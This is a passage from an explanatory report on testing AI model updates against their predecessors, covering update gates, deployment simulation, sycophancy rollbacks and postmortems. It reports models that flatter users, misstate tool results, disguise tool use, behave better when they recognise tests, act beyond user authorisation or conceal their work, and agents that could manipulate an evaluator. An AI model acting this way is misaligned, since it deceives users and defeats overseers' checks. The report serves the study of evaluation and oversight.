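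The researchers ran four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness. Over the 16 runs with the harness, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate accepted 1,244. The gate based 803 of its verdicts on replays, accepting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Of those rejected, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but harmed a protected case, so a gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its own problem would have accepted them. The other 172 had not helped with the failure that prompted them.

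Of the 631 rules that replays showed to help with their own problem, a third also did measurable harm elsewhere. This figure is more informative than the 55%, which depends partly on how many useless rules the agents wrote.

The true share could be higher, because the gate checks so few protected cases. If a rule harmed one protected case in ten, checking two at random would detect the harm only 19% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues therefore describe the 211 as detected conflicts, not an estimate of the total.

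But the true share could also be lower, because the gate does not replay the sessions under the old rules and so has no estimate of how much scores vary by chance. It compares 20 scores (five sessions on four measures) and rejects a rule if any one of them drops by 0.05 or more. If each score had a 3% chance of dropping that far by luck, and the scores varied independently, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. The researchers did not measure how often repeating a replay leads to the same decision.

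Where replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate uses a weaker test, accepting the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer over the next three sessions. This test includes no protected cases. It produced all the verdicts that replay did not, so about two thirds of the accepted rules passed without a replay showing that they did no harm. On a set of command-line tasks where replay was never possible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules.

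The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only two. In the largest test, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The rules themselves, rather than the gate, may have produced these gains. Separating the two effects would require a run in which the agent adopts every rule immediately, which the researchers acknowledge they did not do.

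The harness also raised spending by 72%, counting the cost of the agents' work on repairs. Trials took about twice as long on the command-line tasks and four to nine times as long on the others.

### Rules that pass separately and fail together

A rule that does no harm alone may conflict with another rule, so the harness also replays every saved case under all the rules now in force. It fails the whole set if any score has dropped by 0.05 or more since the harness saved the case.

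In one run, the harness lost its advantage even though every rule had passed the gate. GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, while its collection of rules grew from an average of 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Its lead over the same model without the harness shrank from 0.017 to 0.009 and then 0.006, and in the last quarter it was 0.016 behind. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have given conflicting guidance or that the growing collection competed for the model's attention, but they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

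They give three reasons why the second check could not have caught this decline:

- It replays only saved failures, and the decline was spread over all the tasks.
- It looks for a drop of 0.05 in a single case, and this was a smaller average loss across many.
- A replay may not reproduce which rules the agent would look up in live use.

The first two reasons also apply to other gates. A fixed reference prevents creep only on the cases in the test, and a rule that examines cases one at a time can miss a small loss shared by all of them. A team could add a test of the average score on fresh tasks. The researchers did this for their own analysis by running the unmodified agent alongside.

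The evidence for the decline is moderate. A trend that strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers had such data for five runs, which raises the chance of seeing at least one such trend to about 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed ahead of its unmodified copy throughout the same benchmark while the number of its rules grew from 10 to 47.

The design also assumes that the agent does not work against the gate. The agent cannot edit the gate, the evaluator, the saved cases or the record of accepted rules. But Tayebati and colleagues offer no defence against an agent that stores its changes somewhere else, manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule whose harm doesn't show up in the scores. The agent follows each candidate rule while the gate is still testing it, so a harmful rule can do damage before the gate rejects it.

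Feng and colleagues made the less trusting assumption that a developer may submit any update, including a harmful one, after seeing the earlier results. An agent with that freedom could keep every loss just below 0.05, or write rules that apply only in situations missing from the saved cases. The experiment does not show how the gate would perform against such an agent.

### Gating releases on flips

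*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) improves an agent in rounds, with a gate that counts individual successes and failures instead of using averages. In each round, it runs the current version on a set of development tasks, looks for patterns in the failures, and produces one candidate with changes to the agent's prompt, code or tools. It then runs the candidate on the same tasks and counts the regressions and fixes.

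Each candidate is submitted with a list of the kinds of failure it should repair. The gate favours candidates whose fixes match that list and that cause few regressions, but it has no universal threshold. An accepted candidate becomes the predecessor for the next round.

The table shows four of the 11 rounds on StableToolBench, a test of how well agents use tools.

| Round | Fixes | Regressions | Share of old successes lost | Decision |
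|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | Rejected |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | Rejected |

Round 3 shows how this rule differs from one based on total score. The candidate would have gained 14 tasks overall, more than some accepted candidates did, but it broke 28 that had worked. The round 11 candidate caused no more regressions than several accepted candidates did, but it fixed only two tasks.

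Losses can still accumulate under the gate. The eight accepted candidates made 142 fixes and 25 regressions in total, though none had more than five regressions. A later round may have repaired some of the 25, so the final version may have lost fewer than 25 of the original's successes. Comparing it directly with the original would show how many it lost.

The reported losses of 0.3% to 0.7% in accepted rounds are also surprisingly low, given how much the scores of unchanged coding agents varied in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. Zhang reports no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary on StableToolBench when the agent is unchanged.

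To see what each part of the system contributed, Zhang removed the parts one at a time and repeated the process on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The critic in the last row is a language model that describes the failures. It normally sees only records of what the agent did, not the agent's prompt or code.

| Setting | Success on development tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Fixes | Regressions | Regression rate | Bad releases |
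|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.5% | 34.2% | 214 | 18 | 3.1% | 0 |
| No gate | 81.0% | 35.0% | 230 | 95 | 14.8% | 4 |
| No diagnostic scripts | 74.0% | 31.8% | 150 | 22 | 3.9% | 0 |
| Critic sees the agent's code | 83.5% | 32.5% | 205 | 40 | 6.7% | 0 |

Without the gate, there were about five times as many regressions and slightly more fixes. The system also released four versions whose regressions exceeded a preset threshold. However, the gate rejects candidates with too many regressions on the development tasks, and the table counts regressions on those same tasks. The result confirms that the gate works on those tasks but doesn't show how many regressions it prevents on others, which a team would want to know.

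There is no sign that the gate helped on the held-out tasks, which the system used only once, at the end. The version without the gate scored 0.8 points higher, but that gap is too small to interpret, since the full system's own score on WebArena differs by 1.3 points between the paper's main results (35.5%) and this experiment (34.2%). A gate might reduce regressions without raising the total score, but Zhang does not report the number of regressions on the held-out tasks.

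In every setting, the agent did more than twice as well on the development tasks as on the held-out ones. The system had repeatedly diagnosed, changed and retested the agent on the development tasks, so passing them had become weak evidence of how well it would do on others. This problem seems worst in the last row, where the critic could see the agent's code. That setting gave the highest score on the development tasks but a lower score than the full system on the held-out ones. Testing a long series of updates therefore requires a supply of new test cases as well as a suitable reference version.

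### The US rule for medical devices

US law now specifies which version of some medical software counts as the reference. A company can bring many kinds of medical device to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. In December 2022, Congress added a section on predetermined change control plans, which describe the changes a manufacturer intends to make. Once FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

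Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, only the version that FDA cleared or approved "prior to changes made under the predetermined change control plan" may serve as a predicate. This prevents a long chain of unreviewed versions, each serving as the standard for the next device. For example, if FDA clears version 1 of a program and the manufacturer makes ten planned updates, a company that wants to show that its new device is equivalent to the program must compare it with version 1, even if hospitals are using version 11.

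The reference stays fixed between reviews but can change at a review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that if the manufacturer later submits the modified device and FDA clears it, that device can become a predicate. This resembles Feng and colleagues' earlier suggestion that an automatic policy handle routine updates and experts step in from time to time. Creep is still possible over many reviews, because each newly cleared device can still be slightly worse than its predicate.

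The provision covers comparisons in submissions to FDA, but it does not specify which version a manufacturer should use when testing its own next update. The plan has to specify that version. FDA recommends that the plan contain a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts.

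The protocol has to include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets before making the change. If an update fails to meet them, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission before releasing it. For devices that reach the market by comparison with a predicate, the U.S. Code also allows a plan to be cleared only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to that predicate. This gives the planned updates a fixed reference too, although "substantially equivalent" is a legal judgement, not a numerical margin. A plan could still let a manufacturer compare each update only with the one before it, in which case the criteria would need to limit the total loss since the last review.

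## Evidence from deployed systems

Records of real releases show how teams compare versions in practice and what went wrong when a bad update passed testing. They can't show what share of regressions testing catches, because a company learns of a missed regression only if somebody notices it, whereas experimenters who plant a fault know whether a test missed it.

### What engineers at Google reported

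Google's engineers compared old and new versions of ordinary software on a large scale before language models became popular products. In a 2019 study, Gulzar and colleagues surveyed 117 engineers from 110 teams, interviewed five, and analysed the logs of 2,104 such comparison tests. About 70% of those surveyed compared new versions against one that was already in production or that somebody had marked as good.

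The engineers valued the comparison mostly for finding effects outside the part they had changed. One called it the only sane way to make sure that a change to Google Search hadn't affected more than 100 other features. Another credited it with finding hundreds of bugs that other tests had missed. On a scale of 1 to 10, 58% rated its usefulness 8 or higher. But these are the opinions of people who already used the method, only about 19% of those invited replied, and nobody counted the bugs that the comparisons missed.

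Noise was a common complaint. About 50 engineers reported unreliable results, mainly because their tests depended on outside systems. One team compared a program with itself, and the results still indicated a significant regression. That team could not detect a small or slow real decline.

Sorting the differences was another burden. Of 282,423 logged runs, either 33% or 60% ended with a difference (the article's text and table swap the two figures). Even 33% is about 94,000 runs, and a person has to decide which differences matter. A new feature can change every output and hide the one difference caused by a bug. Teams can exempt known differences, but one engineer complained that Google had no shared tool to make exemptions expire, and a forgotten exemption could hide a later fault. *Program Slicing and Execution Tracing for Differential Testing at Adobe Analytics* describes a similar problem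 at Adobe, where checking differences by hand is so tedious that it severely limits how much of this testing teams can do.

Retraining a language model changes the wording of nearly every reply, so OpenAI has tried comparing how often each version misbehaves instead of comparing replies one by one.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

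1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model checks every reply for each listed behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
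5. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecasts.

In the running example, the engineers would take real requests to tidy a folder, have the retrained model answer each one, and count how often it deletes files without asking. Because the checks apply to each reply directly, they can also count flaws inherited from the predecessor. But they cover only behaviours that somebody has defined, and the accuracy of the rates depends on the model doing the checking.

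The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made forecasts for the three updates between these releases, the first two in retrospect and the one for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes.

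### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. One was to use a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases, all of them real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as the predecessor's.

The difficult prompts cover only harmful content. In 13 cases in that area, a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Only one method was right in five cases, and each time it was the simulation. If the two methods were equally good, all five would favour the simulation about once in 32 tries, so this is reasonable but not strong evidence that the simulation is better. Nine of the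 13 cases were also retrospective.

Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremist content, so the scores could not show a change in either direction.

The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. To compare the two for GPT-5.4, the researchers used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed result improbable:

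L = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies checked and K the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. If neither method were better than the other, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time.

The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

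| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
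| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted a threefold rise that the old model's rate did not indicate. But the forecast in the last row, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do a sum while behaving as though the model had searched for information. The forecast suggested that GPT-5.4 would do this much less often than GPT-5.2, but it did so three times as often. A team that had set a margin for this behaviour would have approved the model based on the forecast, then found that it exceeded the margin in use. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit the method's reliability in its present form.

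The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its error was smaller than the no-change forecast's for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. However, a team does not know in advance which rates will change. Selecting cases this way also guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them.

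OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. It describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, and the researchers did file them publicly before seeing the results. They filed a first set on 6 March, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed the forecasts behind the main results on 20 April, after the release. Both sets beat the no-change assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours but were slightly worse on average.

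The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that model's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit can find rarer behaviours. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit recognises every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have a new kind that occurs in more than 3 in 100,000 conversations.

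### Changed usage and imperfect replay

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations taken from its own period of use. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and A the actual rate. Then

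F / A = (F / R) × (R / A).

F and R use the same model and replay software, so any difference in F/R comes from the conversations. R and A use the same model and cover the same period, so any difference in R/A comes from the replay. If F were 10, R 20 and A 80, changed usage would account for a factor of 2 and the replay for a factor of 4. The two errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

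The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the kind that serves real users. They have since corrected this, but have not yet shown that the correction improves the next forecasts.

The typical behaviour's rate also varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes that OpenAI made to the model's instructions during those weeks. Whatever the cause, the predecessor's rate depends on when a team measures it, so the team should probably replay the most recent conversations.

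### Whether the model recognises a test

A comparison can mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If the retrained agent is no more careful than its predecessor but is better at spotting tests, it would look safer in testing without being safer in use.

To measure this, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also used a monitor to look for places where the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

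| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The model recognized conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these signs because real people wrote the requests. The few real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

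In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. A candidate continues conversations that its predecessor began, and it might notice that it did not write the earlier replies. The experiment does not show whether this would raise the rate of recognition.

### Agents, rare failures and outside testers

Replay is harder when the model can use tools. The files and websites it used will have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services.

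They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, Codex. A model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. The original session becomes less useful when the new model takes a different path, and Gonuguntla found that this is common even with an early switch of models. The close match for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for a successor.

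OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, for the same reason that the 2,000 prompts in the running example would rarely reveal a wrong deletion. It continues to use adversarial tests for these rare failures.

People outside the company don't have the private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 63.9% of cases the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the others. They conclude that WildChat, which consists mainly of short chats, is a much weaker guide to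 tasks with tools and many steps.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, fourteen months before it published this method, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

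The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI scored the new version on test questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

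Expert testers also talked to the model. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

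None of OpenAI's measurements covered sycophancy, but the testers had noticed a difference from the old version in roughly that area. The comparison therefore partly worked. However, OpenAI let a good average outweigh this unexplained change, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to settle the matter because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If people tend to give agreeable replies a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test that counts the ratings then records an improvement. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

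A rule against unintended changes would have helped only if OpenAI had been specific about what it intended. Its stated aim was to make the model's personality feel "more intuitive and effective", which doesn't rule out flattery. If the company had declared that the new version would praise users no more often than the old one, the testers' unease would have given it a reason to count how often each version did so. Automated diffing might have provided that count, but deployment simulation might not have, since the 20 behaviours it covers don't include ordinary flattery. They do include encouraging emotional dependence, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 missed a rise in that behaviour to two and a half times the old rate.

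OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is people's impressions. It published none of the scores, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the testers' warnings deserved relative to the scores.

### Regressions that passed Anthropic's checks

A system can also get worse when nobody has modified the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor replies from Claude to three faults in the software that runs it. One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's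 coding agent, Claude Code, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Another case resembles that of the patches in the old parser. In December 2024, engineers noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

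Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It released changes to a small group first, but the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

Unlike retraining, a change to the server software should not alter the model's replies, so a test for equal distributions like the one by Gao and colleagues is a reasonable standard. The test would have to run on the live system, because checking the server software alone could not reveal that requests were going to the wrong servers. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it has developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably.

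Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Testing failed most clearly for one of them, an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Anthropic tested the instruction for weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. When users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two different models, which the earlier tests had missed, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

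Another change was meant to save money by discarding the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept discarding it at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

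The remaining change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic made it because tests showed much shorter waits and only slightly worse results. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change about a month later. The comparison had detected the loss, but the company had tolerated a larger loss than its users would accept.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had also become better at completing complex tasks but worse at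 staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools or services without permission, even where that could be unsafe.

The comparison with the predecessor revealed regressions alongside an improvement. But OpenAI gave its reason in absolute terms: Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. On the public evidence, OpenAI applied a fixed standard, and the comparison showed that the new model had become worse in some respects. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will look for the root cause, and the predecessor could again be useful for this.

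These articles all draw on the same newspaper report and contain no scores or thresholds, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have released a model that overstepped its limits as often as the previous one. A rule that only limits how much worse a model can be than its predecessor would accept such a model even if both overstepped often, while a fixed standard could reject it.

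## The cost of preserving the predecessor's flaws

Microsoft Excel accepts 29 February 1900 as a date, although 1900 was not a leap year. The error began in an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, where it made leap years easier to handle. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Excel date formatting*, Excel's developers copied the error to make Excel compatible with Lotus spreadsheets.

Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains why the company hasn't corrected the error. Excel stores each date as a number, counting from 1 January 1900. The false day, 29 February 1900, is number 60, so 1 March is 61 instead of 60, and every later date is also numbered one too high. Removing the false day would shift almost every date in existing spreadsheets by a day, and Excel would no longer agree with other programs that use the same numbers. The only problem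 with leaving it in is that the WEEKDAY function returns the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900.

Excel gives the wrong weekday for 59 real days in 1900. Few spreadsheets mention those days, so keeping the error is probably the right decision. But Microsoft could only make that decision because somebody knew about the error and weighed the consequences of keeping or fixing it. An engineer who only compared a new version of Excel with the old one would never have found the error, because both versions have it. A team that assumes the old behaviour is required will keep serious flaws, such as deleting the wrong file, as well as minor ones like this.

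### The case for keeping old behaviour

The presumption is reasonable partly because people have used the predecessor far more than anyone can test the candidate. Suppose the old agent has tidied three million folders and users have reported 30 wrong deletions, or one in 100,000. The retrained agent then tidies 2,000 test folders without a mistake. With 95% confidence, the engineers can conclude only that its error rate is below about one in 667. That limit is 150 times the old agent's reported rate, so they can't show that the retrained agent is safer, even if it is.

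However, a record of use includes only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody has counted the deletions of "Anna". It also covers only the conditions in which people used the system. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. They graded how often and how strongly the models flattered the user, reinforced the delusion, raised the emotional tone or gave harmful advice. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as in the ChatGPT interface. A company that had used GPT-4o safely in one setting would have had little evidence about the other.

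Another reason for caution is that modifications often cause unexpected harm, as Anthropic's server workaround and most of the unintended changes that Testora found did. This supports investigating every undeclared difference, but not rejecting them all, because the other unintended changes that Testora found were repairs.

People may also depend on the old behaviour, as Excel's users do. With a language model, they may depend on qualities the developer never tried to measure.

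### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman also admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

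Two studies examined why people objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional connection, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

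Both samples consist of posts under a protest hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts. The posts help explain the objections but can't show how many users shared them. OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

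OpenAI considered GPT-4o's sycophancy a flaw. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor, GPT-5, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Kirgis and colleagues also found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface.

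Some of the warmth that users missed may therefore have been flattery that OpenAI removed on purpose. But a developer can reduce flattery without making a model cold. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy alongside "calibrated validation", so that a model doesn't do well by withholding empathy. With a prompt that stressed facts, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed far fewer sycophancy tests (7.4% instead of 64.4%) but far more validation tests (41.8% instead of 5.5%). With a different prompt, designed for both kinds of test, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy tests and none of the validation tests. A team that measured only sycophancy would have missed Gemini's extra validation failures.

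The protesters may also have been wrong about what had changed. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages from people in distress. Their average empathy scores were almost equal, at 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Because the loss on advice was 0.42 points, a team that tolerated a loss of 0.5 on any measure would accept the newer model, while a team that tolerated only 0.3 would reject it and lose the better recognition of crises.

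This evidence is fairly weak. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. An automated judge from the first author's company did all the scoring, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. The empathy scores were also so close to the maximum that they might not reflect a difference users could feel. Still, if the finding on crises is right, restoring GPT-4o also restored a serious flaw. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the danger fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

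### What the presumption costs

A strict rule against differences from the predecessor would have blocked some of OpenAI's later fixes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in mental or emotional distress by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI make the update.

Keeping a flaw can also make it harder to correct later. Suppose another team writes a backup program for the agent's files. The engineers notice that the agent requests "Anna" when it means "Anna's notes", so they write their program to look for the shortened name. The backup program now depends on the mistake, and correcting the parser would break it. Each new program that adapts to the mistake adds to the work of correcting it. Excel's developers kept an error that many Lotus spreadsheets already contained, and so spread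 it to many more.

### One repair under four rules

The drawbacks are easier to compare for a single modification. In the earlier example, the predecessor and candidate gave different answers to 900 of 10,000 inputs. Suppose the engineers had retrained the model to repair one kind of mistake and had declared this change in advance. For simplicity, assume the declared change covers only 550 inputs, all among those 900. The changed answers to these inputs are 500 fixes and 50 regressions. The other 350 changed answers are 250 regressions and 100 cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

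| Rule | Decision | What the rule overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identical outputs | Reject, because 900 answers changed | The value of the 500 fixes, and the 400 errors that both versions share |
| (b) No old success lost | Reject, because of the 300 regressions | The 400 shared errors, and any harm from the 100 new wrong answers |
| (c) Limited loss on the total score | Accept, because accuracy rose from 90% to 92% | The 300 regressions, the 400 shared errors, and how serious any of them are |
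| (d) No unintended change | Reject, because 350 answers changed outside the declared change | The 400 shared errors and, if the declaration is vague, the 50 regressions inside it |

Each of the three rejections leaves the team with a system that makes 1,000 errors instead of one that makes 800. That may still be sensible if the 250 regressions outside the declared change include deleted folders and the fixes only improve spelling. The rules account for this difference in severity only if the team weights errors differently.

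The rules also differ in what the engineers must do next. Under rule (b), they have to correct the 300 regressions and can keep the fixes. Under rule (a), no version that contains a fix can pass. Under rule (d), they first have to deal with the 350 changes outside the declaration. The remaining 50 regressions still block the candidate if the declaration states the right answers, but not if it only lists the inputs on which answers may change.

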